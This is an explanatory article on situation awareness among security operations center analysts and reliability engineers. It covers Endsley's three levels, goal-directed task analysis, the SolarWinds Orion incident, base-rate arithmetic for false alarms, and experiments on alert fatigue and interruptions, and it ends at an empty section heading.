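# Situation awareness in security operations centers and software incident response

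## What is situation awareness, and whom does it concern in software operations?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's understanding of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will probably happen next. Researchers first studied it in pilots and later in medicine, driving, power grids and military command. It also matters in software operations, both to analysts in a security operations center (SOC), who watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and to site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep large software services working. Both groups spend much of their time watching automation and have to step in, often at night and at short notice, when it cannot handle a problem.

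### Endsley's definition

Most researchers use the definition of situation awareness (SA) by Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines. A person with SA perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings "within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects their state in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report on people who work with AI systems, dates this wording to 1988. Endsley's full theory, published in 1995, numbers perception, comprehension and projection as levels 1, 2 and 3.

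Suppose a company's file server normally sends very little data out of the network at night, but at two o'clock one morning its outgoing traffic climbs to 50 megabytes a second. An analyst who notices the rise, the hour and the destination address has perception. She does not yet know whether anything is wrong, since a backup or a customer downloading a large archive would produce the same traffic. She looks further and finds no backup on the schedule, no earlier contact with that address, and a recent login from the account of an employee who is on holiday. She reaches comprehension when she concludes that somebody is probably copying the customer database. She reaches projection when she works out that the 400-gigabyte database will be fully copied in a little over two hours at the present rate, and that an intruder who loses this connection may have access through another machine. She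 can then weigh cutting the server off at once against watching a little longer to learn where else the intruder has got in.

In *Contemporary Issues and Challenges to Enable Cyber Situational Awareness for Network Security*, Husák, Jirsík and Yang (2020) compare perception to reading single words and comprehension to understanding a text. Comprehension also depends on the person's goal. A reliability engineer looking at the same curve might first ask whether the network link will have enough capacity for the morning's users.

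Husák and colleagues cite a study of pilots in which 76 per cent of situation awareness errors could have come from problems in perceiving the relevant information, either because a sensor failed or because the pilot missed what it showed. The figure should not be applied directly to corporate networks, because they contain far more to perceive than a cockpit does.

Jiang, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations*, stress that the levels are depths of awareness, although the numbering can suggest a sequence in which a person collects the facts, interprets them and then predicts. Somebody who understands the data is more aware than somebody who only reads it, whatever order the understanding came in. Prediction often comes first. An engineer who knows that a large backup runs on the first of each month expects outgoing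 traffic to rise that night, and notices when it stays flat. Without that expectation, the flat traffic would look normal. Similarly, experience largely determines where a person looks on a screen with thousands of events, so it is hard to accept the view of Husák and colleagues that novices and experts do equally well at perception and differ only in comprehension.

The engineer's expectation comes from a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to explain and predict its behaviour. Mental models and SA differ mainly in how fast they change. Knowledge that backups run on the first of the month is part of a mental model and may stay accurate for years, whereas knowledge that tonight's backup has stalled is SA and may be out of date in ten minutes. Endsley also separates SA, which is a state of knowledge, from the work of reaching it, such as searching logs or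 ringing a colleague. An analyst can search hard and still misunderstand the situation.

### Two jobs

A SOC is a team and its tools for detecting and responding to attacks. The team often works in shifts around the clock. *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs*, a review of the research, argues for studying SA in SOCs because human error there can do damage.

 The 2022 review adds that the growing threat of hybrid warfare makes such knowledge more urgent.

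A SOC gets its data from sensors, which are mostly programs: firewalls, antivirus software, log collectors, and intrusion detection systems that search network traffic for signs of attack. In *Cyber SA*, the opening chapter of a 2010 volume, Barford, Dacier and colleagues note that these sensors report events, which are more abstract than the packets that cross the network. They also caution against reading much into a single report, because an intrusion detection system identifies an event that may be part of an attack, and recognising the attack takes further work.

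The sensors send their reports to a central log-collecting system called a SIEM (security information and event management). It converts records from different sources into a common format, stores them and tests them against rules. One rule might match any server that sends more than ten gigabytes in an hour to an address it has not contacted in the past month. When records match a rule, the system raises an alert, a message that something may need a person's attention.

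Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts do triage: they open each alert, look briefly at its context, and either dismiss it or escalate it, meaning they hand it to a more experienced colleague. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated cases and may isolate a machine or lock an account. A third tier, where one exists, takes the hardest cases and searches for intruders that no rule has caught. In the file-server example, the tier 1 analyst might escalate the case with little more than perception, and the next analyst would then start from whatever notes came with it.

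Dykstra, Rowe and colleagues (2021), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on situational awareness, describe it as a comparison between what should be happening on a network and what is. Analysts have to infer much of both. A log can show that an account logged in, but not whether the person at the keyboard owns the account. Analysts also need to know who the legitimate users are, which devices are authorised and which programs the organisation has approved, but Dykstra and colleagues observe that the records of all this are often incomplete or out of date.

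Site reliability engineers deal mainly with overload, faulty updates and failing hardware. They start from a service target, a number that sets how well a service has to work. A target of 99.9 per cent availability over thirty days allows about 43 minutes of failure, and a team that has used 40 of those minutes by the tenth day has good reason to postpone risky changes. Dashboards plot the measurements relevant to the target, such as the number of requests, response times, the number of failed requests and how close the machines are to their limits. Engineers take turns being on call, when an automatic alert based on these measurements can wake them if the target is at risk.

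By then automation has often tried to repair the fault. Cluster software, which runs programs across many machines, restarts programs that crash and moves work off broken hardware. Load balancers steer requests away from servers that have stopped responding. Other tools start extra copies of a program when demand grows or withdraw an update that causes errors. Many faults are fixed this way without anyone being told. The on-call engineer gets the faults that automation could not fix and, occasionally, one that it made worse.

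### Supervising software

Both jobs are forms of supervisory control, in which a person monitors and directs automation and steps in when it needs help. Analysts and engineers write rules, set thresholds, watch the results and handle the exceptions themselves. Husák and colleagues describe the same shift in other industries, where automation has moved operators from searching for information to making decisions based on what the systems deliver.

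Some operations run too fast for a person to catch an automation error before it occurs. The National Academies use the phrase "on-the-loop" for oversight in which nobody expects a person to do so. The person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. An engineer who discovers that a scaling tool has been adding and removing servers every few seconds is in this position, since the tool may have acted hundreds of times before anyone looked.

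Supervisory control has a well-known drawback called the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people can lose awareness and readiness to take over when automation does the work. For example, a program might slowly use up its machine's memory while cluster software restarts it every night for a month. The service meets its target throughout. Then an update breaks the restart, and the engineer on call has to diagnose a fault with a month of history that nobody followed. She lacks a current picture of the system, and her mental model of that part of it may also be out of date.

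A flight crew using an autopilot runs the same risk, which is why cockpit research is relevant here. But software differs from an aircraft in ways that mostly make awareness harder. It has no physical presence, so an analyst sees a network only through representations such as graphs, logs and alerts, whereas a pilot can also look out of the window or feel the airframe shake. This difference is partly one of degree, since a pilot in cloud also depends on instruments. Husák and colleagues make a similar comparison with soldiers, who can use their own eyes when a sensor is missing. An engineer can log in to a server and list the programs running on it, but another program produces that list, and an intruder who controls the machine can falsify it.

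Software also changes daily. An aircraft's controls stay much the same from one flight to the next, but a large service may receive many updates between two on-call shifts, so an engineer's mental model of it can become wrong within days. In the chapter by Barford and colleagues, the security researcher Sushil Jajodia lists frequent changes in network configurations as one reason defence is prone to error. Both Barford and colleagues and Husák and colleagues say that events in a network unfold orders of magnitude faster than events in physical conflict.

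Security analysts also face an opponent who hides. The attacker chooses the time, place and tools, and defenders can detect the attacker only by analysing what sensors have captured. Each sensor is itself a complex system that an attacker can deceive, so an absence of alerts may mean that nothing is happening or that an attacker has concealed the activity. Reliability engineers may also have missing or misleading evidence, but seldom because someone set out to deceive them.

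### From aviation to "cyber SA"

Husák and colleagues trace the idea of SA to the First World War and the German fighter pilot Oswald Boelcke, who saw the value of becoming aware of an enemy before the enemy became aware of him. *State-of-Science*, a review of SA in individuals, teams and systems, uses Google's index of words in books to show that writers hardly used the term before the late 1980s, when Endsley and others published their first papers. The motive came from aviation, where cockpit automation had in some cases outpaced the crew's ability to keep track of it. Researchers began to study the gap between what operators believed about a system and its actual state.

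Rivals to Endsley's account appeared in the 1990s. Smith and Hancock described a cycle in which a person's knowledge directs their search for information, and the search updates their knowledge. Bedny and Meister concentrated on the mental processes people use to assess a situation. Critics objected that SA was too subjective to measure objectively, and researchers responded with tests such as SAGAT, in which they pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask participants questions with known answers. Endsley later argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that criticisms of the three-level model rest on misreadings.

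Situation awareness entered computer security partly through data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into a single estimate. Tadda, Salerno and colleagues presented *Realizing situation awareness within a cyber environment* (2006) at a data fusion conference. The 2010 volume *Cyber Situational Awareness* then brought together researchers from security, cognitive science and decision science. In the *Preface*, its editors, Jajodia, Liu and colleagues, start from three questions that administrators ask after an incident: what happened, why it happened, and what to do. They define the core of cyber situation awareness as the answers to the first two. This core leaves out prediction, which Barford and colleagues restore in the volume's first chapter.

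For *Cyber situational awareness* (2014), Franke and Brynielsson searched four scientific databases and read and grouped 102 articles. According to Husák and colleagues, most of these articles dealt with the design of cyber SA and with detecting and analysing attacks. They also ran their own search of five databases and found that the number of publications per year rose between 2009 and 2019.

The term "cyber SA" has come to mean both a state of a person's mind and a class of tools. Barford and colleagues attribute awareness to a system, usually the one under attack, and treat human decision makers as an indispensable component of it. Their distant ideal is a self-aware system that protects itself with no human involved. Jajodia and colleagues likewise describe cyber SA as a capability of an enterprise. Ten years later, Husák and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that computers,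 programs and people all make up the situation but only people have knowledge of it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the technical aspect of SA, collecting and fusing data, from the cognitive aspect, a person's mental awareness.

The ambiguity has practical consequences. In the file-server example, the SIEM might raise a correct alert at 2:01, with the address and account name. If the analyst on shift is working through forty other alerts, nobody is aware of the theft even though the tool worked correctly. An analyst can also learn of an intrusion from a phone call while every display looks normal.

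Research on displays has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 54 publications on visualizations for cyber SA and found that most supported only perception and few went as far as projection. Most of the evidence for these designs came from toy examples and demonstrations. A demonstration can show that a forecast appears on the screen, but researchers have to test analysts to learn whether they form correct expectations from it. Jiang and colleagues report that Franke and Brynielsson had already called for research that goes beyond the technical side of visualizations to how they relate to their users' mental states.

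## What does a security analyst need to notice, understand and predict?

To test whether an analyst has formed the right expectations, researchers first need a list of what the analyst should know. An outsider cannot easily write this list, because a network produces far more data than anyone can read and most of it is irrelevant to any decision. Researchers therefore build the list by studying the work itself through cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for learning how people think in a particular job. Goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) is the method in this family most closely tied to Endsley's three levels, and it derives the information a person needs from the job's goals and decisions.

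### How a goal-directed task analysis works

The interviewer first asks what the analyst is trying to achieve, then what decisions she has to make to achieve it, and then what she would want to know before each decision if she could have any information at all. If the interviewer started by asking what analysts look at, most would name the tools they already have, and the list would have the same gaps as those tools. For example, an analyst whose SOC keeps no record of who owns each server might never mention ownership, although it could be the first thing she needs during an overnight incident.

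*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) applies the method to people who direct groups of robots and describes its steps. The researcher identifies the overall goals, divides them into sub-goals, lists the key decisions under each one, and derives the SA requirements, the things a person has to know to make those decisions well. The researcher then sorts the requirements into perception, comprehension and projection, and groups them by subject so that a designer can put related information together on a screen. The same list later supplies the questions for a test of awareness.

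A researcher interviews several people, merges their answers into one tree and asks them to correct the draft. The tree shows what an analyst needs to know while she pursues each goal. It doesn't put the goals in order, because a new alert may send her from containing one intrusion back to finding out what is going on. It also leaves out where the information comes from. For example, it lists "the owner of the server" as a requirement but not "the third column of the asset database", which is only one way of meeting it and may disappear when the software changes. The procedure isn't specific to security, so it could also start from the goals of an engineer who oversees the training of machine-learning models.

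### One branch, worked through

The branch below uses the example of the file server that began sending out 50 megabytes a second at two in the morning. It illustrates the method and does not come from a published analysis.

- Overall goal: keep the organisation's systems secure and working
  - Goal: limit the damage from an intrusion
    - Sub-goal: stop data from leaving the network
      - Decision: disconnect the file server now, or keep watching?

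| Level | What the analyst needs to know for this decision |
|---|---|
| Perception | The rate and destination of the outgoing traffic; when it began; which account is in use; which other machines that account has logged in to |
| Comprehension | Whether the transfer has a legitimate purpose; what the data are and how much has gone; whether the intruder controls other machines; which services depend on the server |
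| Projection | When the copy will be complete; what the intruder will do after losing the connection; what will have stopped working when staff arrive in the morning |

Suppose the analyst reaches this decision at 2:40. At a steady 50 megabytes a second, the intruder has copied about 120 of the database's 400 gigabytes and will have the rest by about 4:13. Disconnecting the server now would protect the remaining 280 gigabytes. But if the intruder copied the customers' bank details first, most of the harm has already happened, and it may be worth watching a little longer to find the other machines. The analyst can calculate these figures from just the facts in the first row and the size of the database, but needs to know what is in the files to judge how much disconnecting the server would help.

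The three predictions also differ in how much software can help. A simple program could work out that the copy will finish at 4:13. The analyst has to predict how this intruder will react from her knowledge of how intruders usually behave, because a program of that kind can't predict it. The effect on staff in the morning depends on how the organisation works, which perhaps only a colleague in another department knows.

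How far ahead a person has to look depends on the process they control. *Goal directed task analysis* (Haffaci, 2021) studied pilots who dock ships on the Saint Lawrence river in Canada. A ship can take up to thirty minutes to stop, so a pilot has to plan a manoeuvre long before making it. A security analyst can face several very different time limits in the same incident. She may have 93 minutes before the copy finishes, a few seconds before an intruder notices a locked account, and several days before a vendor releases a patch.

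### A SOC for critical infrastructure

*The awareness of operators* (2024) reports the first goal-directed task analysis in a SOC for critical infrastructure (services a society cannot do without, such as electricity supply). The study used free-form interviews and interviews with prepared questions with operators and their leaders, a review of documents and incident reports, and on-site observation during ordinary work and real incidents.

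The observation matters because an interview about a past incident depends on memory, and a person who knows how the incident ended may recall the early signs as clearer than they were. In *A human-in-the-loop approach to understanding situation awareness in cyber defence analysis*, Tyworth, Giacobe and colleagues (2013) give a similar reason for adding simulations to their fieldwork, which is that researchers using interviews must rely on retrospective accounts of settings where many things happen at once.

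The analysis produced a goal hierarchy, an overview of the decisions operators make during escalated incidents, and a set of situation awareness requirements for those decisions. These decisions come mostly in the later stages of the work. A tier 1 analyst's quick first look at an alert, while many others wait, would need a separate goal hierarchy.

The study also compared network incidents with security incidents, and found that operators rank their goals and use information differently in the two. This may be because an operator wants to reconnect a substation as soon as possible after a switch fails, but if an intruder cut the connection, restoring it quickly may let the intruder back in or destroy evidence of how the attack worked. The first signs can be identical, so an operator may have to choose which goal comes first before knowing which kind of incident it is, a problem that a single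 list of requirements for all incidents would leave out. *The awareness of operators* uses the comparison to discuss which parts of the process might be automated, and which would fit a model of SA other than Endsley's.

### What earlier studies found

Researchers had studied analysts' work for nearly twenty years by then, usually with other forms of cognitive task analysis. For *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (2005), D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organisations across the US Department of Defense and industry. They presented the results as workflows, which trace the steps of an analysis, and as tables of its attributes. In *The real work of computer network defense analysts* (2008), D'Amico and Whitley used a task analysis of the Defense Department's network defenders to work out what visualizations should do for them. The data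 covered the analysts' goals and decisions, as a GDTA would, but also their tools, their data sources and the hardest parts of the job. *Cognitive Task Analysis of Network Analysts and Managers for Network Situational Awareness* (2010), from an American national laboratory, also ends with a task-flow diagram.

Unlike a goal tree, a workflow records what analysts do with the data they have. It can reveal a step that wastes time, but it may also include a workaround for a bad tool as if it were part of the job. A workflow also becomes outdated faster than a goal tree, because a SOC may replace most of its tools within a decade, while its analysts will still have to decide whether to disconnect a server.

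Neither kind of diagram explains how an analyst gets from thousands of records to an understanding of an attack. *Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response* (Schuster, Fausett and colleagues, 2024) includes a useful description from one investigator, whom managers at a large technology company's SOC had picked as among their most proficient. The investigator separated security events, such as a firewall alert, from informational events, which only record that something happened. An informational event is like security camera footage of a person walking past, which means nothing until another record, such as a fingerprint scan at a door, shows who it was or where they went next. In the file-server case, an employee's login, a holiday calendar and a rise in traffic are each unremarkable alone.

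The investigator worked with systems that index three billion events an hour, but still described the view of an incident as always incomplete. Records of who communicated with whom are available more often than the contents, and growing use of encryption has made the contents harder to inspect. A responder has to infer what is missing, which requires a good mental model of the underlying system. So when hiring, the investigator's team cared more about whether candidates understood how systems work than about which tools they could use.

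A definition of SA that runs from the present into the near future fits incident response awkwardly, because much of what a responder has to perceive happened days or months ago. As the investigator told Schuster and colleagues, "We are not prevention. We are murder investigators." Responders still have to predict, for at least two reasons: the intruder may still be active, and they must judge whether further investigation will be useful. The investigator said one could spend a year taking a piece of malware apart for no benefit, and the judgement depends partly on whether the infected laptop belongs to an ordinary employee or the chief financial officer.

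### Network, world and team

In *A task analysis toward characterizing cyber-cognitive situation awareness*, Gutzwiller, Hunt and Lange (2016) looked for the main areas a human defender has to know about. The word "cognitive" in the title distinguishes the defender's own awareness from what a tool computes. According to Schuster and colleagues, the study involved seven US Navy analysts and used interviews, an audit of the analysts' knowledge and an exercise in which participants draw how concepts relate to one another.

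Their model has three parts. Knowledge of the network covers its hardware and software and how they behave. Knowledge of the world covers new threats and what the wider security community is seeing. Knowledge of the team covers colleagues' procedures, resources and constraints. The file-server decision requires all three, because the analyst has to know what normal traffic looks like on that server, how thieves of customer data usually proceed, and whether anyone with the authority to disconnect a server is awake.

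Schuster and colleagues asked their investigator about the three terms to see whether a model from the Navy would suit a company. The investigator agreed that the terms were relevant but thought "network" was too narrow, because responders now use every source they can get, including records from individual computers. After "knowledge of the world" was explained, the investigator took it to mean the study of attackers' techniques, which is more manageable than knowing every possible threat.

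Knowledge of the team seemed less relevant to the investigator. One possible reason is that a tier 2 investigator at the company normally keeps a case throughout, because handing it over takes a lot of effort and colleagues find it hard both to write good notes and to absorb them. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Navy analysts also tended to keep their own cases. Another possible reason is that the interviewers gave only the terms, without full definitions. One three-hour interview is not enough to establish whether the third part of the model matters less in companies, but the difficulty of handovers suggests that it matters a good deal when a case is handed over.

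The small numbers are typical of the field. Schuster and colleagues cite an aviation estimate that four hours of data collection can cost $2,400 to $16,400, depending on the method and the experts' hourly rates. Security experts are scarce, and SOCs are reluctant to let outsiders watch. Tyworth and colleagues could not record audio or video of the analysts they observed, so their researchers generally worked in pairs, compared notes afterwards, and discarded any observation they could not agree on. *Development of Situation Awareness Measurement for Cybersecurity Professionals* said in 2025 that understanding of how cognition supports specific security tasks was still limited.

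### Where local knowledge decides

The studies agree that analysts need to know much more than what their alerts contain, including what the organisation owns, what normally happens there and what a given machine is for. Another SOC could probably reuse most of the questions in the file-server table, but the answers would differ, and often so would the importance of each question. For example, a night-time flow of 50 megabytes a second would be alarming on a payroll server but unremarkable on one that distributes video. Schuster and colleagues point out that responses also depend on the organisation, since a hospital with malware on its machines cannot act as a shop would.

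Many SOCs lack some of this knowledge. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* draws on interviews with 18 analysts and managers, who most commonly reported low visibility into their own network and the devices on it. Analysts fill such gaps with experience. Kersten (2023) observes that in many SOCs the information that analysts look for depends mainly on their background and tacit knowledge (things they know but have not put into words). New tier 1 analysts usually learn the procedures and systems but seldom learn a method for deciding which evidence a case requires, and Kersten links this to large differences in accuracy between them.

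GDTA can also miss tacit knowledge, because experts may not mention in an interview what has become obvious to them. It helps to watch them work and to ask why they rejected an explanation that a newcomer would have accepted. Even a good analysis will probably cover goals and decisions, which people discuss with one another, more completely than the small cues that first make someone suspicious.

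### Deciding whether to keep using a compromised system

In December 2020, it emerged that attackers had hidden a backdoor, a concealed way into a system, in official updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring software. The backdoor had gone unnoticed for months. The attack, known as Sunburst, affected at least 18,000 organisations. Some of them ran critical infrastructure in Norway and had to decide whether to keep using Orion.

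A Norwegian SOC that was responsible for Orion at several customers registered a bulletin about the weakness after office hours on 13 December. An email from SolarWinds followed early the next morning. The staff had perceived the essential fact the evening before, but they comprehended how serious the attack was only over the course of that morning, while they were also talking to the national security agency. They activated their full response that afternoon.

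Predicting the consequences was harder because operators had to consider what would happen both with Orion on and with it off. An attacker might use it to reach the systems that control physical equipment, but switching it off would leave operators without the program that showed them the state of their networks. One power company found from its own logs that it was affected. It quickly divided its network into separate segments and later, after securing forensic evidence, shut Orion off in the most critical parts. This removed a danger the company could only estimate, but made it less able to monitor those parts and deal with problems early. The attackers seem to have been interested mainly in American targets, but a Norwegian operator could hardly have relied on that in the first days.

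No one person was well placed to predict both outcomes. In later interviews, a representative of the power company said that security staff may not understand how taking a system offline affects operations, while operations staff may not see the threat as especially dangerous. A member of the SOC described a response team that sat together and shared information whether or not it seemed important, because a colleague with different expertise might see what it meant. These accounts support the "team" part of the Navy model more strongly than the technology company's investigator did, perhaps because the decision involved two professions.

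The SOC's help also depended on how well its staff knew each customer's network. They could quickly assess the danger to customers whose network design they knew. If they knew only that a customer had Orion installed, they could offer little beyond general guidance, even though the public reports on the malware were the same for everyone.

The interviews covered Sunburst at only three organisations, all Norwegian, and relied on people's memories. The answers contain little about how anyone monitored the systems before the warning came, perhaps because the questions were about decisions. The power company's representative said that one can always gather more information, and that failing to move forward is perhaps the worst thing to do. A team that waited for every item in a table like the one above would wait too long, so it also has to judge which missing item could still change the decision.

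The choices open to a team during an incident depend on work done long before it. The interviewees recommended dividing an industrial network into closed zones, so that operators can isolate one zone and leave the rest running. Without such zones, the team may have to either tolerate an intruder or stop a physical process. When SolarWinds released its fixes, the power company replaced the affected systems in the most critical parts of its infrastructure instead of updating them. This was sensible if the company feared that the attackers had left something behind that an update would not remove.

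## Why do security analysts lose track of what is happening?

The Norwegian SOC learned about Orion from a bulletin and an email, but analysts usually get no such announcement. Their first sign of an attack is often one alert in a queue of hundreds, nearly all of which turn out to be harmless. Badly written rules cause some of these false alerts, but even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alerts because attacks are so rare.

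### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces one million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false.

Bayes' rule gives the same result as a probability. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all events that are malicious (0.00001). Let d be the share of malicious events that the detector catches (0.99), and f the share of harmless events that it flags (0.001). Then:

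P(attack | alert) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

= 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999) ≈ 0.0098

An alert has just under a 1 per cent chance of being real. Someone who hears that the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks may expect nearly every alert to be real. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson pointed out its importance for intrusion detection in 2000.

A detector that caught every attack would hardly improve matters, since the chance would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. Lowering f helps far more:

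| Harmless events flagged | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real | Work at five minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% | 55 minutes |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 99 per cent of attacks, but a stricter rule usually catches fewer. One manager interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* said that he could remove every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks. Suppose a stricter rule flags 0.01 per cent of harmless events and catches 80 per cent of attacks. An alert then has a 7 per cent chance of being real, but two attacks a day raise no alert, compared with one every ten days with the 99 per cent detector.

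The calculation may overstate the work, because false alerts often come in groups. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, describe a scheduled security scan that set off 15 alerts in four hours. An analyst who recognises the scan can dismiss all 15 together. But real attacks can also be rarer than in the example. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

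### What analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts disagree about how much false positives matter. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, 15 of the 18 interviewees said that false positives were not a major issue. But of the 20 practitioners surveyed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst, one of 21 people interviewed after the survey, who put the share of false positives at 99 per cent and said the team still had to look at them.

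Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a false alarm. The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed distinguished a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from a benign trigger, where the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. Every time one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, the sale set off a false alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. An alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the company has decided to keep that version. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99 per cent were benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the tools worked.

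Benign triggers still take up analysts' time, and a more accurate detector would not remove them. Analysts have to know what the organisation is doing to recognise these alerts as harmless. One SOC saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team in the next seats, who did not know what it was. The traffic came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC.

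Tuning is another likely reason for the disagreement. Everyone interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* adjusted their rules by hand when false positives appeared, and a team that does this well may stop seeing false positives as a major problem.

### Alert fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three measurements: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds a limit suited to that SOC.

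This definition makes fatigue measurable, but it also covers cases in which nobody is tired. Three analysts working eight hours each have 24 hours for the 84 hours of work in the first row of the table, so they would leave most alerts unopened even if they were well rested. Alahmadi and colleagues give a more psychological description, in which the tedium of checking alarms wears analysts out and eventually makes them less responsive. A SOC should find out which problem it has, because rest breaks will not make up for a shortage of analyst hours.

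Analysts cope by taking shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and excessive trust in tools' severity scores. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47 per cent said they processed alerts by severity. This is sensible when there is no time to read everything, but an intruder whose actions raise only low-severity alerts may go unnoticed.

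The 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target is a common example of alert fatigue, although there is little evidence that alert fatigue was the cause. Target's new detection software, which cost $1.6 million, caught the malware. A SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* describes the reasons as unknown.

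### Missing the signal

Controlled experiments give better evidence of what rare signals and heavy load do to people. For Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, 24 volunteers from an American air force base and the surrounding area watched columns of network addresses for 40 minutes. They had to press a key whenever the newest entry matched an earlier one in its column. The display changed either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5 or 20 per cent of the changes contained a match. Six people worked under each combination, and on average they caught the following shares of the matches:

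| | Matches in 5% of changes | Matches in 20% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 changes a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 changes a minute | 56% | 77% |

Speed had the largest effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.47. (This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.) Time on watch had an effect of 0.21. Detection stayed at about 80 per cent for half an hour and fell to 69 per cent in the last ten minutes. Rarity had an effect of 0.18. It seems to have mattered only at the higher speed, but with six people in each group this pattern just missed statistical significance.

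These numbers probably do not carry over directly to a SOC. A response counted only if it came within three seconds, whereas an analyst can usually open an alert when she is ready. A simple program could also have found the matches. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge this but say the task represents the period after a new kind of attack appears, when people have to look for it themselves because no rule exists yet. They also think real attacks make up much less than 5 per cent of events.

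In a 2018 study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent carried an attack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. People miss a larger proportion of signals when signals are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If a filter blocks most malicious emails, the few that get through are rarer, so the person reading them is more likely to miss each one. Removing harmless alerts from a queue does the opposite, because it raises the share of real ones. AI that screens alerts could therefore make people more or less likely to miss attacks, depending on whether it removes attacks or harmless alerts.

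### The "Cry Wolf" experiment

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) used a simulated alarm screen called Cry Wolf to test the effect of false alarms. They recruited 52 volunteers, mainly through computing email lists and university security courses, and analysed the results of 51. Each alarm reported that one account had logged in from two cities in less time than the journey should take. The volunteers had a guide with typical travel times and other advice, and decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

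One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 true and 43 false ones, a false alarm rate of 86 per cent. (Layman and Roden use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false. In the million-event example this is 99 per cent, while the 0.1 per cent is the share of harmless events that the detector flags.)

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms | Effect size |
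|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms that people escalated | 83% | 86% | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | 0.56 |

The effect size here is a rank correlation, which is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when everyone in one group scores above everyone in the other.

The base rate explains most of the fall from 80 to 33 per cent. A person who escalates 80 per cent of true alarms and 20 per cent of false ones would escalate 20 true alarms and 5 false ones in the first group, so 80 per cent of her escalations would be right. In the second group she would escalate 5.6 true alarms and 8.6 false ones, so only 39 per cent would be right, although she is just as good at telling them apart. The two groups were about equally accurate over all their decisions, averaging 75 and 76 per cent.

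The extra time is harder to explain this way. The second group spent 21 seconds on each alarm and the first group spent 16, although both had the same guide and neither knew how reliable the alarms were. Layman and Roden suggest that the second group saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which they cite, fits this explanation. People who had trained on alarms that were 52 per cent true later caught more threats than people who had trained on alarms that were 12 per cent true. Caution may also have slowed the second group, since one volunteer in it reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat.

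The experiment does not rule out that false alarms harm detection. Each person in the second group had only seven true alarms to find, so each miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points. The group's average was lower (69 per cent against 78), although its median was slightly higher. The session also lasted under an hour, too short to reproduce months of false alarms.

### Interruptions

Analysts also lose track of an investigation when something interrupts it. In *Task Interruptions Undermine Cyber Defense* (Vieane, Funke and colleagues, 2017), participants in a simulated analyst's job answered emails either between alerts or while investigating one. The emails slowed them down in both cases, and those that arrived during an investigation also made later judgements about the threat less accurate.

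Interruptions do not always reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Slifkin and Neider, reported in *An In-Depth Examination of Interruptions’ Effect on Email Classification Behavior*, limited interruptions made people slower but better at classifying emails. The difference may be due to the task, since a person can judge many emails by rereading them, whereas an analyst in the middle of an investigation has to remember several findings. In the file-server case, she may have ruled out a scheduled backup and be about to check the login when an email arrives. If she has written nothing down, she may later repeat the first check or wrongly believe that she has done the second. Holding routine messages until an analyst has closed her current alert would therefore make sense.

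### Seeing an alert without understanding it

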